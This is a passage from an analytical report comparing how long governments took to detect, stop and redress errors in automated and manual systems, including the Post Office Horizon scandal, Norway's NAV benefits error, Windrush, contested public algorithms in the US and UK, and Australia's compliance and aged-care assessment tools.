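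*High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation*, by the subpostmasters' barristers Green, Donnelly and colleagues (2020), presents the outcome as a lesson in advancing a realistic case, with careful evidence from experts and other witnesses. That is sound advice to a defendant, but the Post Office very nearly won because it had more money. It spent more than £100 million on the dispute, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*. The subpostmasters settled for £57.75 million days before the December judgment, and legal and funding costs took most of it, leaving about £12 million between them.

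### The appeals, the drama and the Act

The civil judgment did not quash any convictions. The Criminal Cases Review Commission, which investigates possible miscarriages of justice, sent cases back to the courts. In December 2020 a Crown Court cleared the first six people, and on 23 April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 more convictions, including Hamilton's and Misra's. The court held that the Post Office's failures of investigation and disclosure had made fair trials impossible, and were so serious that the prosecutions should never have gone ahead.

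Appeals had to proceed person by person, and many of those convicted did not come forward. Some had died, and others wanted nothing more to do with courts. In January 2024 ITV broadcast *Mr Bates vs The Post Office*, a four-part drama about the campaign. The following week the prime minister promised a law to clear everyone. According to the Post Office's *Overturned Convictions and financial redress*, the government introduced its bill on 13 March, and Parliament passed it on 23 May, the day after the prime minister called an election.

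The *Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024* quashed every conviction within its scope on 24 May 2024. It covers prosecutions by the Post Office and by public prosecutors in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. Nobody had to apply or show that Horizon had caused the shortfall. The government accepted that this would clear some guilty people, and it requires those claiming compensation to sign a statement that they did not commit the crime.

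Officials then had to find the people Parliament had cleared. Of 944 records from the Post Office and the Crown Prosecution Service, 40 contained too little information to trace a conviction, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Quashed convictions management information* (2025). By December 2025 the ministry had identified 611 people in England and Wales cleared by the Act, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Victims* (2026), a summary of the minister's figures. The courts had cleared another 101 people there before the Act passed. The Scottish Government's *Post Office (Horizon System) Offences (Scotland) Act 2024 implementation* reports 64 people cleared under Scotland's own Act. The Northern Ireland Department of Justice's *Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024* (2025) reports another 21, which brings the total to about 800.

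The Act excludes convictions that the Court of Appeal had already considered. The ministry found 19 people in England and Wales ineligible for this reason, and they may fairly feel that appealing early counted against them. The Act also excludes convictions from prosecutions brought by other departments. The Department for Work and Pensions prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters for benefit fraud with the Post Office's support, and in July 2026 campaigners were complaining about delays to its review of those cases, according to Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026).

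### How long each stage took

The Post Office stopped prosecuting long before it admitted that its demands for money had no sound basis. The time to response and the time to redress therefore need to be measured separately for the prosecutions and the demands.

| Lag | Start and end | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Warning lag | The 1998 review came before the national launch in 1999 | Zero |
| Response lag, prosecutions | 1998 to 2015 | About 17 years |
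| Response lag, demands for shortfalls | 1998 to Fraser's judgment of December 2019 | About 21 years |
| Redress lag, people convicted | 2015 to the Act of 24 May 2024 | About 9 years |
| Redress lag, other subpostmasters | December 2019 until most claims were settled, before August 2026 | Less than 7 years |

The 1998 review arguably should not count as the first warning, because developers always find faults before a launch and the review did not show that any branch's accounts were wrong. If the first warning is dated instead to the subpostmasters' reports of 2000, the warning lag is about a year and each response lag is two years shorter. Even with the later date, the prosecutions continued after the first warning for three times as long as Robodebt's averaging did.

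A court exposed the errors and Parliament reversed the convictions, which gives the self-correction view some support. However, criminal courts had convicted people on the same evidence for 15 years, and the High Court examined it properly only because 555 people found a company willing to fund their case. The policy-failure view explains why the Post Office resisted for so long. Freeths notes that the Post Office had received millions of pounds from subpostmasters for shortfalls, and recorded the gain instead of asking why the figures didn't add up. But the prosecutions ended after a lawyer inside the system read the evidence and understood what was wrong with it, not because of public pressure. This fits the human-dependence view better.

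### Redress in 2026

The *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026), a government release, divides the claims between three main schemes.

| Scheme | Who it is for | Claims received | Claims settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon Shortfall Scheme | Subpostmasters who had shortfalls | 14,609 | 12,260 |
| Group Litigation Order scheme | Members of the lawsuit without convictions | 486 | 457 |
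| Horizon Convictions Redress Scheme | People whose convictions were quashed | 535 | 505 |

By 30 September 2026 the schemes had paid £1.731 billion to more than 14,000 people, and 87 per cent of claims were settled. At the end of July, 1,023 claimants in the shortfall scheme had not accepted their offers, and the Post Office was still assessing another 1,326 claims. Running the schemes had cost £126.1 million in legal fees by the end of June (*Post Office Horizon redress legal costs data as of 30 June 2026* (2026)).

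The Post Office had received 2,417 eligible shortfall claims by March 2021. More than 12,000 arrived later, so anyone who measured the harm by the first claims would have missed five-sixths of it. The redress lag for this group could have looked much shorter in 2022 than it does now, because most of the victims had not yet come forward.

Victims may settle a claim without receiving enough. Christopher Head, whom the Post Office falsely accused of stealing more than £80,000, waited 744 days for his settlement. In Nation.Cymru's *Horizon redress scheme ‘not a success’*, he says some people accepted offers because they were exhausted, and that the government was "marking their own homework" when it called the group litigation scheme a success. He also acknowledges some received more than they had claimed.

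The government has since tried to answer some of these complaints. It announced an independent review for claimants who had been refused a fixed payment because they lacked evidence. A second review, due to open in November 2026, is for people who accepted £75,000 and now think it was too little. The convictions scheme will close to new claims on 31 July 2027.

### The inquiry and the police

The government set up an inquiry in September 2020 without the power to compel witnesses. Subpostmasters objected that it would be a whitewash, and in 2021 the government gave it statutory powers. Its chair, the retired judge Wyn Williams, held 226 days of hearings and took oral evidence from 298 witnesses, according to Hodge Jones & Allen's *Volume 1 of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry’s Report*. Testimony and documents revealed that prosecution witnesses had changed their statements at the Post Office's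 prompting and that lawyers had withheld evidence helpful to the defence. Even with statutory powers, Williams could not compel oral evidence from Jane MacLeod, the Post Office's chief lawyer during the lawsuit, who lived in Australia and refused to give it.

Williams published the first volume of his report on 8 July 2025. It covers compensation and the scandal's effect on people, which he called "disastrous" (Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025)). He found that at least 13 people may have taken their own lives because of the scandal. One of his 19 recommendations was that the government and the Post Office should agree on what "full and fair" compensation means (Post & Parcel's *Post Office Chair on Horizon*). Ministers had promised it for years without defining it. Williams also recommended redress for close relatives, and the government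 expects to start processing their claims in early 2027.

The remaining findings, on who was responsible, had not appeared by 30 November 2026. Williams had said in July that they were still some months away.

The police are also waiting for them. The national investigation, Operation Olympos, is focusing on 15 suspects and has interviewed 12 of them under caution, Rowe reports in *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe*. It has more than 50 people of interest, and nobody has yet been charged. Investigators have eight million documents to work through. In May 2026, the officer in charge warned that the work could take up to five years longer unless he could nearly double his team of 111, according to Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation*. After more funding, the team had grown to 135 by November.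 It aimed to send files to prosecutors in late 2027 or early 2028, about 28 years after subpostmasters first reported the shortfalls.

The Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, has more than 20 investigations of its own into lawyers and law firms. It has referred MacLeod to a disciplinary tribunal over her failure to give oral evidence.

### The software before Horizon

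Some branches used an accounting program called Capture between 1992 and 2000. A 2024 report by the consultancy Kroll found that Capture too was probably faulty, Lloyd writes in *Post Office scandal*. The government opened a separate compensation scheme in October 2025 and had paid out more than £9 million by the following September. It has also ordered an investigation into other software that branches used before Horizon.

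The 2024 Act does not help people convicted because of Capture, since it applies only to branches where Horizon was installed. They must appeal individually, as Horizon's victims once did. By November 2026 three of their convictions had been referred to the Court of Appeal, according to a headline in NewsNow's *Horizon Scandal News*. Capture had been out of use for 24 years when Kroll reported on it, and probably nobody would have investigated it without the publicity about Horizon.

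## Whether automation made the errors slower to correct

If law and politics caused most of the harm, as Henman argues about Robodebt, errors officials make by hand should last about as long as errors made by software. Official inquiries have examined large cases of manual errors in Norway and Britain. In Norway, welfare caseworkers, prosecutors and judges misapplied European law for 25 years. In Britain, immigration officials treated lawful residents as illegal migrants because they had no papers.

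### Norway's rule against travelling while sick

The Norwegian National Insurance Act required people on three sickness-related benefits to stay in Norway unless NAV, the welfare agency, approved their travel beforehand, and it limited time abroad to four weeks a year. But since 1994 Norway has belonged to the European Economic Area (EEA), which extends the EU's single market to three non-EU countries. EEA rules let recipients travel within the area without permission, and they override Norwegian statutes. A woman on sick pay who visited her family in Germany without asking had done nothing wrong, but NAV could stop her benefit, demand back what it had paid her during the trip and report her for fraud.

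The error spread through NAV's circulars, the internal instructions that caseworkers follow instead of interpreting the Act themselves. The official inquiry's report, *Blindsonen* ("The Blind Spot", Norges offentlige utredninger, 2020), says that the head office, which issued the circulars, assumed that the appeals office or the National Insurance Court, a specialist tribunal, would correct any mistake. When recipients challenged the rule, NAV conceded their cases but left the circular unchanged. *On the Edge*, by law professors Eriksen and Ikdahl, describes a case that the tribunal heard in 2011, in which NAV had refused sick pay to someone staying in Spain. After that person went to the Court of Appeal, NAV conceded that European law entitled them to the money. Australia's Department of Human Services handled its tribunal losses in much the same way.

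NAV used software to find travellers, by tracking the IP addresses they logged on from, but people made the decisions that followed. If more than about 60,000 kroner was at stake, NAV often reported the recipient to the police. Prosecutors and courts largely relied on NAV's view of the law. When one defence lawyer raised EEA law, he was told the accused had to follow "Norwegian rules". Even the Supreme Court imposed a prison sentence for unauthorised stays in another EEA country.

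Nordic Labour Journal's *How Norway got EU benefit regulations wrong for seven years* gave an early figure of 2,400 people branded as benefit cheats. Eriksen and Ikdahl say at least 7,510 people received wrongful decisions and the error affected at least 64 criminal convictions.

The inquiry found no record of any employee warning that NAV was applying the rules wrongly, though a few had expressed doubts informally. In *A Social Security Scandal with Deep Roots*, Talleraas (2019) recalls hearing in 2015 and 2016 that officials applied the rules inconsistently. The nearest thing to an early warning came in June 2010, when NAV's director asked the ministry whether the tribunal's ruling against a similar rule for unemployment benefit might also affect one of the sickness benefits. The ministry seems to have considered only unemployment benefit. A European court confirmed the ruling in 2013,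 but the ministry still did not review the other benefits.

In June 2017 members of the tribunal ruled directly that the circulars were wrong. Some of their colleagues overlooked the issue and kept deciding cases without mentioning EEA law, which let NAV regard the rulings as unclear. The tribunal could have settled the matter with a larger panel, but its head did not convene one. NAV's head office approached the ministry only after the tribunal announced in November 2018 that it would refer the question to the European court. NAV changed its practice in June 2019, initially only for future cases. The next month its fraud investigators pointed out that innocent people might have gone to prison. NAV had reported another 33 people to the police between August 2017 and the change in practice.

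The Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that the practice had been unlawful since 1994, so the warning lag was about 16 years and the response lag was nine years. If the director's question is too tentative to count as a warning, the warning lag was 23 years and the response lag was two. The redress lag was more than a year. By July 2020, NAV had reversed decisions for at most 1,720 people, less than a quarter of the number it eventually identified.

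### Windrush and the missing papers

The Windrush scandal takes its name from a ship that brought Caribbean migrants to Britain in 1948. They and those who followed came as citizens of the United Kingdom and its colonies. A 1971 Act confirmed that people who had settled by January 1973 could stay, but the government gave them no documents to prove it and kept no proper records. The official review, *Windrush Lessons Learned Review* (Williams, 2020), says this combination "set the trap".

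From 2012 ministers pursued a "hostile environment" policy, which made employers, landlords and public services check people's immigration status. People who had lived in Britain for 40 or 50 years lost jobs, homes and benefits. When they asked the Home Office to confirm their status, some caseworkers demanded proof of residence for every year, although nothing in the department's guidance required it. A 2006 instruction had told staff to accept any reasonably persuasive evidence, such as having married and raised a family in the country. Some officials were therefore stricter than the written rule, whereas Norway's caseworkers followed a circular that was itself wrong.

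Nobody knows how many people the policy harmed. The Home Office reviewed about 2,000 Caribbean cases and found that it had detained or removed 164 people even though they had arrived before 1973. It thought it had most likely acted wrongfully in 18 of those cases. By March 2020 a taskforce had given 8,124 people citizenship or proof of their status.

Williams found that the Home Office was receiving complaints by 2007, and that call centre staff remembered hearing as early as 2009 from people who could not get work. Immigration lawyers warned in 2013 that poor records would cause people harm under the planned landlord checks. The next year the department estimated that 500,000 people might struggle to document their status. Harlow (2020), in *Windrush*, credits a Legal Action Group study of nine victims in 2014 and a later campaign by *The Guardian* and its reporter Amelia Gentleman. In April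 2018 the home secretary apologised and set up the taskforce.

The start of the Windrush scandal is harder to date than the launch of a computer system. Officials refused to let one man return from a holiday in Jamaica in 2001, which makes the warning lag at least six years and the response lag about 11 years. For the landlord checks, the warning lag was zero because lawyers objected before the checks became law.

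The Windrush compensation scheme opened in April 2019, a year after the apology. The National Audit Office's *Government's compensation and financial recognition schemes* (2026) says few people applied at first because awareness and trust were low. The Home Office, which had caused the harm, also judged the claims. By December 2025 it had reached final decisions on 10,696 of 11,133 claims, according to Parallel Parliament's *Windrush Compensation Scheme* (2026), though a final decision can be a refusal.

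### The lags side by side

| Case | Where the error lay | Warning lag | Response lag | Redress lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Formula | Zero | 5 years | 8 to 19 months |
| Post Office prosecutions | Software | Zero | About 17 years | About 9 years |
| Dutch all-or-nothing repayment | Officials' reading of the law | Zero | About 10 years | 3 to 5 years |
| Norway | Officials' reading of the law | About 16 years | About 9 years | More than 1 year |
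| Windrush | Officials' demands for proof | At least 6 years | About 11 years | Less than 8 years, to a decision on most claims |

The Dutch repayment rule belongs with the human errors, because no computer was needed to decide that a parent with a missing receipt should lose the whole year's benefit. With it included, the three human cases have response lags of nine to 11 years, longer than Robodebt's five but shorter than the Post Office's 17. Governments can therefore take a decade to stop an error even when software didn't cause it.

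The warning lags differ more. In Norway and in the early Windrush cases, the law changed while an old practice continued, and nobody had a specific reason to check it. Robodebt and Horizon were new projects, so lawyers and developers had a reason to examine them before launch. Buying a computer system may therefore prompt an early warning, although the Australian and British governments made little use of the warnings they received.

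Two hand-picked comparisons cannot show how much delay automation adds. Survivorship bias affects the human cases as much as the automated ones, because an official's mistake that a supervisor corrects within a week never leads to an inquiry. The human cases also involved computers. The Home Office passed people's details to the benefits, tax and driving licence authorities, in one man's case the day after it first wrote to ask him for evidence.

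A fair test would track a large sample of errors, including small ones, in agencies that handle similar cases both by hand and by computer. No published study appears to have done this or otherwise compared correction times directly. The closest evidence concerns single decisions, not how long an agency takes to abandon a faulty practice.

### More errors at once

Norway's 7,510 known victims averaged about 300 a year nationwide, while Robodebt's online system sent out 20,000 notices a week. Staff had been averaging incomes by hand for more than a year before the system's full launch, but the public outcry came only afterwards. The system also made recipients do work that staff had done before, so volume was not the only change. Still, the higher volume probably brought the problem to public notice sooner.

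The volume of debts did much less to shorten the response lag, since the government defended the scheme for almost three more years. The volume may even have prolonged the defence, because admitting that one debt was unlawful meant questioning debts worth more than a billion dollars. The Home Office faced a smaller potential bill from what its 2006 instruction called "a steady trickle of applications", but it took longer to act.

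### The same error for everyone

A class action lets one person sue on behalf of many others if their claims raise a common question. Robodebt suited this well because a court could decide once, for everyone, whether averaged income can prove a debt. Windrush had no such question. One caseworker might reject a man's school records and another might ignore a woman's payslips, so a court would have to consider each refusal separately.

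Inconsistency also makes an error harder to notice. *Hvem skal passe på rettsstaten?* ("Who will look after the rule of law?"), a Norwegian book on the NAV scandal, says that different parts of NAV understood a "stay" abroad differently, and that this is one explanation offered for why the error lasted. NAV also handled each report of a problem separately. Williams similarly found that the Home Office failed to "join the dots" between its cases.

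Uniformity makes an error easier to correct only after somebody has identified it. Norway's circular applied the same wrong rule across the country, but the recipients were not organised and very few of their lawyers noticed the EEA question, so no collective case exposed the error. Once the error was known, NAV had to search its files for people who had travelled within the EEA. By July 2020 it had reassessed 14,409 repayment cases and reversed decisions for 843 people. Australia's department could find its victims more easily because it knew which debts it had calculated by averaging.

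The Post Office case falls between these. Horizon had many bugs that affected different branches at different times, but the subpostmasters shared a contract and a computer system. That was enough for 555 of them to sue together, and their case helped people who had not joined it. National Audit Office figures show that the Post Office expected a few hundred claims when it opened the scheme for other subpostmasters in 2020, but it received many times that number.

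Collective action seems to have shortened the response lag for Robodebt and for the Post Office's demands for money. It can do less to shorten the redress lag if officials have to assess each person's losses separately, as in the Netherlands. In the Post Office scheme for the 555, claimants who took a fixed sum waited an average of 224 working days from registration to final payment, compared with 521 for those who had a full assessment.

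### Trusting the computer

Belief in Horizon delayed correction, because criminal courts presumed that the system worked and the subpostmasters could not get the records they needed to show otherwise. But Norway's courts trusted NAV's reading of the law almost as readily, even though the rules that contradicted it were public. People defer to official agencies as well as to machines. In the Post Office case, software added secrecy about the evidence, which made misplaced trust harder to correct.

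Staff do not always believe a computer, either. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop (2020)* studied workers at an American child welfare hotline who used a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. For a time the system sometimes showed them a miscalculated score, but their decisions matched the correct score, which they had not seen, better than the wrong one. The study suggests that they were drawing on the call itself or on other records. Robodebt stopped officers from investigating each mismatch, so equally sceptical staff would have had less independent information to check the result against.

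### Nobody who had made the decision

Automation ought to make errors harder to report, because a person who receives an automated debt may find no official who can explain it. In Norway, however, a human decided every case, and this did little to speed up correction. Caseworkers relied on the circulars, the officials who wrote the circulars relied on the tribunal, and the tribunal thought its job was to rule on individual cases. Finn Arnesen, who led the inquiry, concluded that nobody had acted against their better knowledge. NewsInEnglish.no's *Still no accountability after NAV scandal* reports that a second parliamentary hearing ended with no one held personally responsible.

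Human decision-makers helped some Windrush victims once their instructions changed. Gloria, a care worker who had arrived from St Kitts at age ten, lost her job in 2011 because she had no British passport. She spent seven years trying to prove who she was. The Windrush taskforce then confirmed her status in an hour without asking for more documents.

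## Whether other errors, and later ones, were caught sooner

People remember the scandals partly because they lasted a long time, so they may be poor evidence of how quickly governments usually correct an automated error. Two research teams have assembled larger collections of disputes over algorithms, most of them far less famous. Australia's record since Robodebt also gives some evidence of whether a government catches its next error sooner after a scandal.

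### Two collections of disputed algorithms

In *The Fall of an Algorithm*, Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024) studied 40 algorithms that critics wanted organisations to abandon. The researchers started with cases they already knew, then found more by searching the web and three databases of AI incidents and by asking academics and campaigners. They deliberately looked outside the United States, but 24 of the 40 cases still came from there. They chose systems from varied fields, including welfare, policing and chatbots, with enough public documents to build a timeline. They stopped adding cases when new ones taught them nothing more about how such campaigns unfold. By the end of 2023, organisations had abandoned 24 of the 40 systems.

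The team published its coding as a spreadsheet, the *Fall of an Algorithm Case Database*. It records how long each system ran before criticism began, and how long the organisation then took to abandon it. It gives both intervals only in broad bands: under a month, under a year, or a year or more.

The two intervals resemble the warning lag and the response lag, but the first ends and the second starts at public criticism. Warnings that stayed inside the organisation, such as the 2014 legal advice on Robodebt, do not count, so the spreadsheet tends to overstate the warning lag and understate the response lag.

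Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026), in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, coded 43 disputes. They found 87 candidates by searching one incident database for words such as "lawsuit" and "protest", adding news reports, and taking further cases from two earlier studies, one by Johnson and colleagues. They kept only disputes in which identifiable people made specific demands of an identifiable organisation, and they too stopped when new cases added nothing. They give each dispute's length in whole years, with a zero if it ended in the year it began and a plus sign if it was still going on in 2026.

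Leaving aside the Dutch benefits affair, 15 of the 43 disputes were mainly with a public authority, and 13 of those 15 are also on the earlier list. The two collections are therefore largely the same cases timed in two ways, so agreement between them is weaker support than it looks.

### How long public authorities took

Neither team published medians for public authorities, but their data allow a rough calculation. This calculation counts unfinished cases at their length so far, so the resulting median is a minimum.

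| Collection | What the interval covers | Public cases | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson and colleagues | Launch to first public criticism | 19 | Between a month and a year |
| Johnson and colleagues | First public criticism to abandonment, where it happened | 13 | More than a year |
| Johnson and colleagues | Launch to abandonment | 24 | At least 4 years |
| Pi and colleagues | Length of the dispute | 15 | At least 3 years |

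The last figure could rise to five years if none of the six unfinished disputes ever ended. Pi and colleagues also count a campaign against police facial recognition in the Indian city of Hyderabad as over within a year, although the campaigners got nothing and are still appealing. Counting that dispute as unfinished too would raise the upper limit to seven years.

Robodebt was fairly ordinary by these standards. The department relied on averaging from 2015 to 2019, about as long as the typical public system on Johnson and colleagues' list ran before its owner abandoned it. The Post Office prosecutions and the Dutch repayment rule lasted much longer than most.

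Here too, critics usually spoke up within a year of the launch, and most of the delay came after that. Authorities took more than a year after the first criticism to give up nine of the 13 public systems that they had used and then abandoned, at least in part.

Many of these disputes are about surveillance, however, and a police force that keeps using facial recognition despite objections has not necessarily made an error. The seven public disputes over benefits, health care and education most closely resemble the scandals. Their median is five years, and will stay five years however long the two unfinished ones last. Seven cases are too few to show much, but Australia also took five years to stop averaging after the first warning.

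Disputes with companies and other private bodies were shorter, lasting a median of two years in Pi and colleagues' data. Some ended quickly because the critics failed, as a hunger striker outside the AI company Anthropic did. But Johnson and colleagues also found that consumer products were dropped sooner than systems that organisations use to judge people. Someone who dislikes a chatbot knows it is there and can stop using it, whereas a benefit claimant may not know that an algorithm is involved and cannot take her claim to another government.

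### Days in England, fourteen years in Idaho

In 2020 the pandemic prevented pupils in England from sitting their A-levels, the school-leaving exams that decide most university places. The exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to adjust the grades teachers had proposed. It lowered nearly 40 per cent of them, and state schools did worse than private ones. The prime minister, Boris Johnson, called the results "robust" and "dependable". After protests and threats of legal action, the government dropped the algorithm within days and gave students their teachers' grades.

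In 2011, Idaho's health department introduced a formula to set individual budgets for people with disabilities who received care at home under Medicaid, and the formula cut many of those budgets. Recipients sued in 2012 with the help of the American Civil Liberties Union, and the state refused to reveal the formula, claiming it was a trade secret. Their lawyers then argued that people could not meaningfully contest a cut without knowing how the state had calculated it. The lawsuit eventually forced the state to disclose the formula, and the court found it arbitrary and unconstitutional.

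In 2017 the state agreed to replace the formula and improve appeals. It had not fully done so eight years later, when a court held the department in contempt and appointed an official to supervise it. Pi and colleagues list the dispute as unresolved after 14 years, but Johnson and colleagues record in their spreadsheet that the formula was abandoned in 2016.

Both dates are defensible. Under the settlement, people whose budgets the formula had cut kept their original budgets, so the worst of the harm to them ended long before the case did. The delay came from building a replacement. A correction time of 14 years for Idaho therefore includes the time the state took to prevent a repeat, which the response lag leaves out.

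Even if the count stops at 2016, Idaho took years to do what England did in days. Pi and colleagues attribute quick endings to a combination of three conditions: the harm was immediate, people could see who had caused it, and the organisation had an easy alternative. England met all three. Students across the country received their grades on the same day and could compare them, so the pattern was easy to see. The teachers' grades already existed, and accepting them did the government little harm beyond embarrassment.

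A secret formula set a separate budget for each recipient in Idaho, and few people outside the programme would have noticed the error. The state had no replacement budgets ready, and more generous ones would cost it money every year. The recipients' lawyers spent about 2,000 hours on the case and more than US$40,000 on expert advice. On this account, the speed of a correction depends less on how bad the error is than on whether the government has an alternative it can easily adopt.

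Arkansas falls between the two. In 2016 it began using an algorithm called RUGS to decide how many hours of home care Medicaid would pay for, and nearly half of recipients lost hours. One recipient wrote asking the state to turn off the algorithm and return to human assessment. Nobody in the state could explain why that person's hours had fallen. Officials called the algorithm "much more objective" than human assessors and pointed to recipients who had gained hours. They also argued that people should exhaust the agency's appeals before going to court, but the court disagreed.

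A state court struck down the algorithm in 2018. Officials had to find another way to allocate care at short notice, and in 2019 they introduced a different algorithm. Litigation continued until a 2023 settlement, which requires the state to explain future cuts in detail. Johnson and colleagues report that three plaintiffs received US$460,000 while hundreds of people with similar losses received no compensation. Arkansas dropped its first algorithm sooner than Australia stopped averaging (about two years versus more than four), but Australia repaid far more of its victims.

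### Courts, reporters and early notice

Johnson and colleagues found that systems stopped by courts or regulators took much longer to end than those their owners gave up voluntarily. Critics sue when an organisation refuses to give way, so the stubborn cases are the ones that reach a judge, and the finding doesn't show that courts cause the delay. In one exception from the *Fall of an Algorithm Case Database*, a judge in São Paulo suspended facial recognition on the city's metro in 2022, within a month of the first criticism, though a higher court lifted the suspension later that year.

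Agencies sometimes responded to news coverage within two weeks. Oregon's human services department had spent four years trying out a tool for screening child abuse reports, and decided to drop it two weeks after an Associated Press story about similar tools. A United States senator had contacted the department immediately after the story. The day after reporters published an investigation, the federal health department promised to change how the country allocates donated livers. *Computer Weekly* wrote about seven subpostmasters in 2009, but the Post Office kept prosecuting. The Post Office had far more to lose by admitting a fault, since it had already used Horizon's figures to convict people.

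The best results came from publishing a system before using it. Missouri released its planned rules for deciding who qualified for home care and invited comments. Legal aid groups and researchers worked with home care nurses to fill in assessments for 1,200 patients, and found that the rules contained logical errors and would end care for many people. The state delayed the change and revised the rules. When the new rules took effect in October 2024, fewer people lost care than early projections had suggested.

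New Zealand's government halted a plan to score children by their risk of abuse before anyone used the scores on real families. Critics had objected that a proposed study would treat children like "lab rats".

Robodebt also had a warning before launch, but it was in a confidential file, whereas Missouri's critics could publish their warning. Missouri had also not yet spent years defending its rules.

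Repayment was much rarer in the collections than in the scandals. Johnson and colleagues found that in most cases where an organisation dropped a system it had used, the organisation never reviewed the decisions already made. Oregon, for example, did not reopen its closed child welfare investigations. England's regrading and Idaho's restored budgets were exceptions. By this measure Australia, the Netherlands and Britain did unusually well, probably because the scandals had become too large to ignore.

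### The errors nobody has counted

These collections include an error only after somebody has noticed it and complained in public, which can make detection look much faster than it is. Suppose governments launched 100 faulty systems in 2015. Critics find 30 within a year, find another 30 after ten years, and never find the other 40. Someone who compiles a list in 2023 will have only the first 30, and will report that critics find a faulty system within a year. The median for all 100 is ten years.

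Some of the recorded cases came close to staying hidden. A research paper revealed that Pittsburgh's police had spent more than a year testing software to predict where crime would happen. American landlords had used YieldStar, a program that suggests rents, for about 18 years before ProPublica published its investigation in 2022. The public learned about Amazon's tool for screening job applicants only after the company had dropped it because it was biased, and quiet decisions like that usually leave no trace.

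Amazon's case also shows that the opposite bias is possible, making correction look slower than it is. If a benefits office finds and corrects a fault within a week, nobody campaigns about it and no researcher records it. The collections therefore leave out both the quickest corrections and the errors that last indefinitely, and nobody knows which group is larger.

Court records have the same problem. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) examined 168 legal cases about algorithms from 2012 to 2025. Challengers won 102 of the 120 cases that had finished, counting settlements of at least US$50,000 as wins. Their success depended heavily on evidence. Those who obtained at least some information about how the system behaved won 101 of 109 cases, while those who obtained none won one of 11.

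Stewart warns against concluding from this difference that access to evidence would correct most errors, because the difference almost certainly reflects which cases reach court. A lawyer is unlikely to take on a client who has no evidence, and a strong case makes it easier to persuade a judge to order disclosure. Evidence was also not always enough to win. Six cases against online platforms failed even though the court had examined the algorithm in full, because American law protected the companies from liability.

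The subpostmasters fit this pattern, because they won in the High Court after it made the Post Office hand over Fujitsu's fault records. But they reached that court only because a funder thought they might win, and a list of court cases leaves out people who never found a funder.

### Australia's next error: the Targeted Compliance Framework

Australia uses the Targeted Compliance Framework to penalise unemployed people who miss appointments or do not meet other conditions of their benefit. The harshest penalty is cancelling the payment. From April 2022 the law required officials to use their judgment about whether to cancel, but the automated process kept cancelling payments as before, which was unlawful.

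External lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023, and the government paused the cancellations in July 2024. The warning lag was 17 months and the response lag was 10 months.

The long warning lag resembles Norway's, where the law also changed while an existing practice continued.

The response was six times as fast as the response to Robodebt, but the circumstances were unusually favourable. The royal commission's report, published only two months before the lawyers raised the problem, was mainly about what happens when officials ignore legal advice on automated welfare decisions. Stopping the cancellations also threatened far smaller savings than the government had promised from Robodebt. Even so, officials took ten months to stop taking away people's income without legal authority.

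### The aged-care algorithm

Australia introduced a new way to assess older people for home care in November 2025, after the royal commission had reported. An assessor visits applicants and enters their answers into the Integrated Assessment Tool. One algorithm then sets their funding level and a second sets their place in the queue, according to Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* (2026). The assessor still helps to plan their care but cannot change either result, even if it is plainly wrong for the patient. One family complained that their mother, who had a progressive neurological disease, faced a wait of 10 to 11 months.

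Assessors had expected an *override*, the power to replace the system's result with their own decision. HelloCare (2026), a news site for the aged-care sector, says the government removed it at launch without consultation or announcement. Lynda Henderson, who served on the group that helped design the tool, called the outcome a betrayal of what the group had intended.

The warnings came quickly.

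| Date | Who gave the warning or responded | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 9 February 2026 | Monique Ryan, an independent MP | She asked in Parliament whether the reforms were "robo aged care" |
| April 2026 | Commonwealth Ombudsman | He announced an investigation |
| July 2026 | Inspector-General of Aged Care | The office named flaws in the tool among the causes of older people's decline |
| July 2026 | The government | It announced that assessors could refer results they thought wrong to the department |
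| 6 October 2026 | The health department | It published some of the rules behind the calculation |
| 26 October 2026 | Commonwealth Ombudsman | He found the department's conduct unreasonable and asked for an override |
| November 2026 | A Senate committee | It called for an immediate change in the law to allow one |

Ryan's question, reported in Egan's *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm* (2026), followed complaints from care providers and the public, so the first warning probably came earlier. The warning lag was about three months at most. In *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026), the Australian Human Rights Commission supported the investigation and asked for human oversight and accessible reviews. In the *Submission to the Support at Home Program Senate Inquiry* (2026), the Inspector-General of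 Aged Care also blamed long waits, higher prices and recipients' fees, so the tool was only part of the trouble.

Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* quotes the Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, as saying that the department "did not, and may still not, understand" important parts of the law it had created. He thought a reasonable person would lack confidence that the system was fair. According to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care algorithm unfair*, which relays a report in *The Guardian*, he found that the department's public statements about trials and consultation described earlier versions of the tool. He also found that the department had neither checked that all assessors held the required clinical qualifications nor carried out the royal commission's recommendations on making automated decisions transparent.

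That last finding is the most direct evidence that Australia had not learned. But the investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically sound, and Anderson recommended that independent experts do so. Nobody has yet established how many older people received too little care because of the algorithm. People have good reason to distrust the system, but its results have not yet been shown to be wrong, unlike Robodebt's debts.

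### What the government has done about it

Ministers said the system "isn't always getting it right" and promised an independent review, due in the first half of 2027. On 16 October, ten days before the Ombudsman's report, the government announced stronger review for some decisions. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that the government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027. Anderson doubted that the procedure announced in July, referring individual results to the department, would be enough.

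His doubts are reasonable, because a referral corrects one person's result if an assessor has the time and confidence to pursue it, but leaves the rule in place for everyone else. The department that ran Robodebt also corrected debts one at a time.

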